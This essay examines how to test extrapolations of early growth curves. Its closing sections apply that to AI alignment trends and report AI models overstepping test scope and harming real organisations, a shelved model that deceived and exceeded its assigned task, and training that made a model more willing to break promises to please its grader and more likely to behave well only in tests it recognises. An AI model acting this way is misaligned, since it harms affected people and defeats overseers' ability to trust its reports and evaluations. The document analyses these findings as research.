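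The failures are much better evidence about how extrapolations fail than about how often they do, because a mechanism does not depend on how anyone chose the example. Early data from a logistic curve contain almost no information about its ceiling, whether the curve describes a famous epidemic or a simulated population. In the AIDS case, the incubation period alone was enough to slow yearly growth. One well-documented case can establish that this happens and how. Forecasters can then look for similar features in a new series, such as a long delay between cause and measurement, although they can't infer from one case how often such delays ruin a forecast.

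## Checks that expose a weak extrapolation

Forecasters can run the six checks below on a curve before anyone knows the outcome, using little more than the original data and a fitting program. Each check catches some of the errors in the earlier cases and misses others, and some checks also reject forecasts that turned out well.

### Refit the curve at past dates

One check is to remove data points one at a time, starting with the latest, and refit the curve after each removal, recording the ceiling and turning point. If the ceiling has risen with almost every new observation, or the turning point has always fallen close to the end of the data, there is little reason to trust the latest fit.

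The 2014 overdose forecast fails this check because its predicted peak moved further away with each added year of data. The forecast depended on an average second ratio, which was 0.959 with data to 2009, 0.974 with data to 2010 and 0.988 with data to 2011. At any given growth rate, a ratio of 0.988 puts the peak more than three times as far ahead as a ratio of 0.959. IHME's central forecast of COVID-19 deaths was also unstable, falling by a quarter and then rising again within about a month.

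Pearl and Reed's 1920 population forecast would have passed this check for decades. They calculated their population ceiling from three census counts at equal intervals. The table repeats that calculation with counts 50 years apart, taken from Texas A&M University.

| Last census used | Fitted ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1890 | 251 |
| 1900 | 186 |
| 1910 | 174 |
| 1920 | 180 |
| 1930 | 195 |
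| 1940 | 179 |
| 1950 | 209 |
| 1960 | 264 |
| 1970 | 326 |
| 1980 | 372 |

In 1919 a careful forecaster would have seen the estimated population ceiling falling and suspected that 197 million was too high. From 1900 to 1940 the estimate stayed between 174 and 195 million. It began to rise steadily only with the 1950 census, when the baby boom was already under way. Hubbert's estimate of total oil production in the Lower 48 was also stable for nearly 20 years, but it was too low.

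One accurate forecast from a past date is weaker evidence for an extrapolation than an estimated ceiling that stays stable when the data change. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) credits Verhulst with using the first five American censuses to predict the population of 1940 to within 1 percent. Even if the claim is right, he could not have determined from those censuses where growth would stop. The counts of 1790, 1810 and 1830 give a ceiling of about 80 million, and those of 1800, 1820 and 1840 give 145 million.

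The test should use the figures that forecasters had at the time. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, returned to his curve of American AIDS cases after ten years and found that some of the old data had changed by up to 80 percent.

### Fit rival curves

One check is to fit several formulas that match the data about equally well and compare their forecasts for the date that matters. If the forecasts differ widely, the data are not enough to settle the question, even if each curve has a small margin of error.

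In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 formulas from the literature on forecasting technology and divided them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They tested the formulas on simulated data, so they knew which process had generated each series, and found it easier to identify a class of possible formulas than the best one. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, they conclude that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

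One remedy was to combine the forecasts of several plausible formulas, and the combined forecast tended to be more accurate than the individual ones. This works best when the formulas make different errors, according to *Forecasting*. Averaging a dozen single-wave curves would not have predicted a second wave of COVID-19, because they all assume there is only one.

The usual advice to prefer the simpler formula often doesn't help either. *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve* notes that the Gompertz and logistic curves have the same number of constants, and finds no particular reason to expect the Gompertz to fit a wider range of data. Yet for the same inflection point, the Gompertz ceiling is 36 percent higher than the logistic one, because more of the Gompertz curve's growth comes after that point.

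Modis has more confidence in a good fit. By his own count, he had fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, and he argues that a close match between data and a large section of an S-curve is itself a reason to believe that growth is logistic. The censuses of 1790 to 1910 are a difficult case for that argument because they closely matched nearly half of Pearl and Reed's logistic curve, but the Gompertz curve fitted to the same censuses had a ceiling almost ten times as high.

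Fitting several formulas to the same early data would have exposed most of the failed forecasts, including those for AIDS and American oil, where different formulas gave very different totals. Sometimes one formula is enough, if the forecaster looks at all the constants that fit the data. Castro and colleagues did this for Spain and obtained opposite forecasts.

But the check also raises false alarms. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 components stays within 6 percent of Moore's yearly doubling from 1959 to 1965, and fits his five chips about as well. It predicts 985 components for 1975, which is much further from the outcome than Moore's forecast. A wide spread between forecasts is therefore a reason to publish a wide range, but it doesn't prove that the central forecast is wrong.

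### Look for an independent estimate

Some evidence about the ceiling or the growth rate may come from outside the series, such as from a survey, an order book or a physical limit. In Sandberg and colleagues' test with five noisy points, supplying the true growth rate moved the average estimate of the ceiling from 0.88 to 1.04, when the true ceiling was 1. The true values of the five points rose from 0.007 to 0.27, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, which was larger than each of the first three values.

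The average estimate came much closer to 1, but the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19. If those figures describe the spread between trials, a single estimate was no more accurate, with a typical error (bias and spread combined) of about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. Sandberg and colleagues warn that any one trial is far more uncertain than the averages suggest. Their starting assumption about the ceiling also favoured an answer near 1, so the experiment only modestly supports their advice to learn as much as possible about the process behind the curve.

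The survey of HIV infections, the nuclear order books and the small share of Americans who had caught COVID-19 by April 2020 all gave good reason to doubt the forecasts at the time.

An independent estimate can also be wrong, and checking a forecast against it can make the forecast worse. Baker's forecast from births put the maximum American population at about 160 million, so anyone who used it to check Pearl and Reed would have lowered a ceiling that was already too low. Estimates of total American oil published within a few years of each other ranged from 150 to 590 billion barrels, and a forecaster had no objective way to choose between them.

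### Treat an early ceiling as a lower bound

Because early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating that estimate as a minimum. With no other information, they say, a forecaster might assume that the chance of the ceiling exceeding any level x is y/x, where y is the current level. The chance of passing 2y is then one half, and of passing 10y, one in ten. They add that this reasoning doesn't really suit S-curves, which spend most of their time near the bottom or the top.

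Several failed forecasts were correct as lower bounds, since the American population, AIDS cases and COVID-19 deaths all passed the predicted totals. Sandberg and colleagues mention another example, a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

Modis compensates for the bias towards low ceilings by fitting each series several times, with different weights on the data points, and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

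*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) used some 35,000 simulated fits to derive a rule of thumb: if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. Pearl and Reed's data covered 47 percent of their fitted curve, and the censuses were accurate to well within 10 percent. The rule would have given them a range of about 158 to 237 million for the ceiling, but the US population passed 237 million in the 1980s. The simulations assumed that growth was logistic, and nobody could confirm that the data covered half the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

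The lower-bound rule fails when growth slows late. Suppose the growth rate has fallen to a share H of its original value by the time the quantity reaches y. A logistic curve then implies a ceiling of

y / (1 − H)

If the true slowing term is H = 1 − (y/L)^α, where L is the true ceiling, the logistic formula is correct only when α is 1. When y is a quarter of L, the formula estimates the ceiling as L/2 if α is ½, because growth has slowed early, and as 4L if α is 2, because growth has hardly slowed yet. The estimate is therefore an upper bound in the second case. Sandberg and colleagues instead make the upper bound an exception that applies when slowing sets in quickly at low levels, but that is inconsistent with this calculation for exact data and a logistic fit.

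The rule can also fail if conditions change. Lockdowns stopped the outbreaks in Chinese provinces far below many of the ceilings fitted before the inflection point. Even where the rule holds, a lower bound is of limited use to a hospital manager, who also needs to know how bad things could get.

### Damp the trend

Damping means assuming that a trend will fade. An ordinary linear forecast takes the latest level S and adds the latest trend T for each step ahead, giving S + mT after m steps. The damped version is

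S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) · T

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. With S = 100, T = 10 and φ = 0.8, the forecasts are 108, 114.4 and 119.5, and they level off at 140. Without damping, they pass 140 after four steps and reach 200 after ten. The program chooses φ by testing how well each value would have predicted the next observation in the past.

The best evidence for damping comes from the Makridakis (M) competitions, which compare many forecasting methods on large collections of series. Forecasters fit each method to the first part of a series, and the organisers score its forecasts on the rest. On the 1,001 series of an early competition, methods with a linear trend typically overshot at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, reran those series and found that damping cut the average error from 18.1 to 16.2 percent. The reduction was small one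 step ahead (from 8.7 to 8.3 percent) but larger 18 steps ahead (from 24.8 to 21.7 percent).

Later competitions mostly supported simple methods. Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted models to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition in *Why the damped trend works*, and the selected model included some damping for 70 or 84 percent of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. In M4, with 100,000 series, an equal-weight average of forecasts ranked third on the yearly data and the median of four simple models ranked sixth overall, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022). *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a simple combination used as a benchmark.

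More complex methods won M5, a contest in forecasting retail sales. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) attributes the best results to combining many models and applying them to large numbers of similar series. Someone with a single short growth curve doesn't have many similar series to learn from.

The competitions are also weaker evidence for damping a growth curve than the averages suggest. In a subset of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined in 1985, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and damping gave no real improvement there. A rival system that damped every trend produced forecasts that were much too low whenever growth was strong. The yearly forecasts also extended only six years ahead.

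The same damping gives mixed results when applied to three earlier cases. In the table, φ is 0.9 per decade for the straight line through the 1900 and 1910 censuses. For the other two cases, φ is 0.9 per year and damps the percentage growth.

| Forecast | Undamped | Damped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population in 2020, from 1910 | 268 million | 191 million | 331 million |
| Components per chip in 1975, from 1965 | 65,500 | 3,700 | 32,000 |
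| Nuclear capacity in 2000, from 1975 | 56,000 gigawatts | 780 gigawatts | 350 gigawatts |

With damping, the nuclear forecast is no longer absurd, but the other two are worse. Damping would also have lowered METR's 2025 extrapolation, which was already too low. The nuclear result also depends heavily on φ. A value of 0.95 gives about 3,100 gigawatts, and a few data points are not enough to determine the right value. Damping would have helped with AIDS because a damped upward trend levels off but never turns down, so it would not have predicted the decline that Bregman and Langmuir expected.

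### Write down what would count as a change of conditions

One check is to list, before publishing, the conditions the forecast depends on, how to measure each one, and what value would cancel the forecast. The measurements have to be separate from the quantity being forecast. Baker's conditions on births and immigration met that requirement, but those of Pearl and colleagues did not.

Modis argues that a forecast from a growth curve already allows for every type of event that occurred while the data were accumulating. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the period covered by the data. They said it had happened many times, so another launch would not excuse a failed forecast. Only a new type of event, such as a nuclear war, would. By this standard, Pearl and Reed could not have blamed a failed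 forecast on an ordinary war or recession, because the United States had been through several between 1790 and 1910. People can still disagree about whether an event is new or a larger version of an old one.

Writing down the conditions each forecast depended on would have given early warning in several cases. Births in the 1940s would have been grounds for withdrawing one population forecast, falling orders for withdrawing the nuclear forecast within a few years, and the missing stay-at-home orders for withdrawing IHME's. Written conditions would not have helped with AIDS, because the long incubation period was there from the start and the curve was wrong even under existing conditions. Forecasters can also list only the conditions they can imagine, and Hubbert could hardly have listed the fracturing of shale in 1956.

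Even a good list can reveal a change only after it has begun. The other five checks cannot reveal it at all, because they use data and knowledge from before the change. For example, any calculation from the censuses of 1790 to 1910 gives the same answer whether or not a baby boom follows in the 1940s.

In the table, "caught" means the check would have given good reason to doubt the forecast before it failed, or soon after conditions changed. The last row shows a forecast that succeeded.

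| Forecast | Refitting | Rival curves | Independent estimate | Lower bound | Damping | Written conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population, 1920 | Missed until 1950 | Caught | Missed; pointed lower | Held | No better | Caught in the 1940s, if based on births |
| AIDS, 1990 | Too few data | Caught | Caught | Held | Better | Missed |
| US COVID-19 deaths, April 2020 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Held | Unclear | Caught |
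| Lower 48 oil total, 1962 | Missed | Caught | Inconclusive | Not applicable: discoveries had peaked | Not applicable | Missed |
| Nuclear capacity, 1975 | Caught | Caught | Caught | No fitted ceiling | Much better | Caught |
| Chip components, 1965 | Passed | False alarm | None available | No fitted ceiling | Worse | No change to detect |

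## What the cases imply for trends in the behaviour of AI models

Developers and critics of AI also draw conclusions about future models from a handful of past ones. They are interested in alignment-relevant behaviour, meaning measured conduct that bears on whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Examples include deceiving a user and exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. METR's task-length trend, by contrast, measures what models can do.

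### Who extrapolates, and in which direction

The *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes a "continuity argument" from past models. Earlier Claude models could not hide dangerous goals reliably across heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared if they had such goals. Anthropic saw none, and concludes that its training tends to produce models without such goals and that a broadly similar new model probably lacks them too.

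Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been of theirs. It also had some evidence from experiments in which its researchers tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But the experiments used the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4, so the result may not hold for newer models.

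In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that they extended this rating to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February and *Risk Report* (2026) of August both include experience with prior models among their grounds. The August report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

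Three days after publishing its April update, Anthropic (2026) narrowed the section on extrapolating to future models so that it covered only failures similar to those found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

Others think well of current models but won't extrapolate from them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains "very worried about alignment in the future" (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Cotra writes that it is "hard to confidently bound risk even over a horizon of months" (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

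Some researchers extrapolate that undesirable behaviour will increase. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that reward-seeking grew while OpenAI was training one of its models, and wrote: "We therefore expect reward-seeking to increase in future models."

### Four ratings and a reversal

Anthropic's public ratings of the risk from misaligned models form a series of four points. The last comes from a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which describes the rating's change from "very low" to "low".

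| Date | Anthropic's rating | Rating from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Very low | *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Low | *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* |

Anyone who extrapolated the first two ratings would have expected the risk to stay very low. But the ratings are a poor basis for a curve, because nobody can say how far "low" is from "very low". The category also changed from "sabotage" in the February report to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August report, so the ratings may not measure exactly the same thing. CDC's yearly AIDS counts similarly changed meaning when it widened its definition of AIDS.

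A risk rating also combines how often a model attempts something harmful with how likely the attempt is to succeed. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model to date, but rated the overall risk higher than before because the model was more capable and worked more independently. If a new model fails half as often per task but handles three times as many important tasks, the number of failures rises by 50 percent.

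Actual failure rates are hard to combine into a trend. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version of Mythos Preview attempted destructive actions in 0.3 percent of cases in one of Anthropic's studies, and it was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in a related study. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) A later model, Claude Mythos 5, did much worse in a different test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

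Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, and with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. This is seventy times the 0.3 percent for the other Mythos model, but the two figures come from different conditions and do not form a trend in either direction. The institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking task and live internet access, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

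People disagree about whether such incidents are evidence about alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress some hacking incidents were the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Mythos 5 incident and three others to poor operational security and to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that earlier system cards had described both issues. Classifying an incident as a misconfiguration leaves it out of the data on alignment, which makes the record look better.

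OpenAI had a clearer reversal after it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

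The next model in a series can therefore behave worse than the last, even when it is more capable and comes only weeks later. This is one reversal at one company, so it doesn't establish an upward trend in deception. Whether a company shelves a model also depends on its standards for release. But the case shows how a series can omit bad results, because a graph of failure rates for released models would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra and make progress look smoother than it was.

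### How training changed what a model responded to

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

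Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They took checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from an o3 run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor to be honest.

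| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, and the gap widened by 62 points with a margin of error of about 9, so chance can't explain the difference. A broader test on 14 sets of coding tasks used harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's preference again tended to grow during training, though its strength varied between tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

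Promise-breaking rates moved in opposite directions in the two versions of the test. A tester who ran only the version in which the grader rewards honesty would have seen the rate fall from 24 to 9 percent and might have extrapolated it towards zero. But the same training made the model far more willing to break a promise when it believed the grader wanted that. A failure rate can therefore fall because the model has learned more about what graders reward, even if it is no more committed to honesty.

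The finding is limited because OpenAI had not given these checkpoints safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaved. The invented documents also reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking to well below its original rate in both versions, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The promise test included only two checkpoints, which is enough to show that a change occurred but not what shape it took.

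### Low risk that depends on limited capability

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

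METR's review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR had already taken this position a year earlier, in a review that relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

This matters for extrapolation because capability is changing quickly. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling every few months, and Kinniment and colleagues say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If models have done little harm mainly because they were not capable of more, several harmless generations are weak evidence about a generation that is capable of more harm, just as the slowdown in COVID-19 cases under lockdown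 was weak evidence about what would happen after lockdown ended.

### An invented series with a hidden floor

Suppose that a developer runs the same 500 tests on each new model and records how often it misbehaves. The figures here are invented. In one version, the failure rate falls by 35 percent with each generation and heads for zero. In the other, it falls faster at first but levels off at a floor of 2 percent, the lower counterpart of a ceiling:

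- towards zero: 12 · 0.65ⁿ
- towards 2 percent: 2 + 10 · 0.53ⁿ

Here n is the number of generations since the first model, and the results are percentages.

| Generation | Towards zero | Towards 2 percent | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | |

Over the first four generations, the two versions never differ by more than half a percentage point, or two to three failures in 500 tests, which is well within the sampling error. Four generations later, one model fails more than three times as often as the other. The developer would need well over 10,000 tests of each of the first four models to tell the curves apart reliably.

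Even a floor of 3 percent is compatible with the data. The curve 3 + 9.2 · 0.48ⁿ gives 12.2, 7.4, 5.1 and 4.0 percent, all within one sampling error of the series that declines toward zero. The latest measured rate in that series is 3.3 percent, so the developer could not rule out that nearly all the possible improvement had already happened. Early data on a growth curve leave its ceiling uncertain in much the same way.

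The example makes forecasting easier than it is in practice, because it assumes that the tests stay the same, that each generation is an equal step, and that one formula applies throughout. Real generations are not equal steps, as Anthropic acknowledged when it gave its continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview. A curve plotted against release dates could also look quite different from one plotted against capability or the amount of training.

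### How far the comparison holds

The invented developer, like many of the earlier forecasters, has few data points and does not know the floor. Real developers also intervene between observations. Anthropic described changes it had made to its alignment and security practices in the month after the hacking incidents, and Cotra writes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The next models will therefore come from a different process, as China's COVID-19 cases did after the lockdowns. Forecasts can prove too alarming if such changes work, or too reassuring if they fail.

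Conditions can also change inside the test. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, warned that alignment results may be less informative if models know when they are in a test. If a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, then

measured failure rate = p · (1 − a)

where p is its failure rate when it does not recognise a test and a is the share of tests it recognises. Take another invented case in which p stays at 10 percent while a rises from 0 to 30 and then 60 percent over three generations. The measured rate falls from 10 to 7 to 4 percent, and a straight line puts the next model at 1 percent. Nothing has improved except the model's ability to recognise tests. The long incubation period of AIDS distorted the early case counts in a similar way.

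The comparison is also weaker because a failure rate must lie between 0 and 100 percent. When the rate is already high, a forecast of it can't be wrong by a factor of ten, the way the nuclear forecasts were. Forecasts of rare, serious failures can still be that far off. Rates of 0.1 and 0.001 percent look almost the same on a graph, but the first means a hundred times as many failures.

Developers can also train a model to do well on the measure itself, whereas nobody could train the American population to match a census forecast. Chipmakers did work towards Moore's law, but they could meet it only by putting more transistors on a chip. Training a model to do well on an alignment test may improve the behaviour the test is meant to measure, or it may improve only the score, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell which. Højmark and colleagues explain that more training may not solve the problem,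 because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets high scores, so training does not penalise it.

On the other hand, if a failure rate levels off at 2 percent, this control lets developers look for the cause and change the training, an option Pearl and Reed never had. The floor is therefore not fixed, just as Hubbert's total for recoverable oil was not. Developers can also test the same model thousands of times, vary one condition at a time and examine many checkpoints from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues learned more from two checkpoints and a controlled comparison than they could have from a longer series of released models tested in only one way.

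Alignment-relevant behaviour has no known growth law. Epidemiologists can expect an epidemic to slow as the virus runs out of people to infect, even if the exact curve is uncertain. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect the deception rate of AI models to fall by a constant percentage with each generation, or to follow a logistic curve. The mathematics of early growth curves therefore does not carry over directly, and extrapolation is less reliable because forecasters have even less basis for choosing a formula.

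### Alarming trends are no safer to extrapolate

These difficulties apply equally to trends that look bad. In the o3 experiment, the gap grew from 16 to 78 points between the early and late checkpoints. Another increase of the same size would take it to 140 points, but the largest possible gap is 100. The growth therefore has to slow, but two checkpoints are not enough to tell where.

A third invented series shows how wide the range of forecasts can be. Suppose that the deception rate in three successive generations of a model is 2, 4 and 8 percent. If the rate kept doubling, it would reach 128 percent after four more generations, which is impossible. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent fits the three figures closely and predicts about 61 percent for that generation. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 15 percent predicts just under 15 percent. It gives 2.0, 4.2 and 7.4 percent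 for the first three generations, which are too close to the original figures to tell apart with 500 tests of each model.

Højmark and colleagues have reasons for their forecast beyond the trend. Companies are using much more reinforcement learning, and predicting what a grader will reward works on many different tasks. More capable models are also better at working out how developers train and test them. These reasons make an increase more plausible, just as Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models support its continuity argument. Neither set of reasons is enough to predict how large the change will be or when it will stop, and both could fail if developers change how they train models.

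A company that takes an alarming trend too seriously may delay a useful model, but releasing a dangerous model because a trend looked reassuring may do much more harm. This difference is a good reason to take more precautions against what the alarming forecast predicts, but it does not make that forecast more likely to be accurate.
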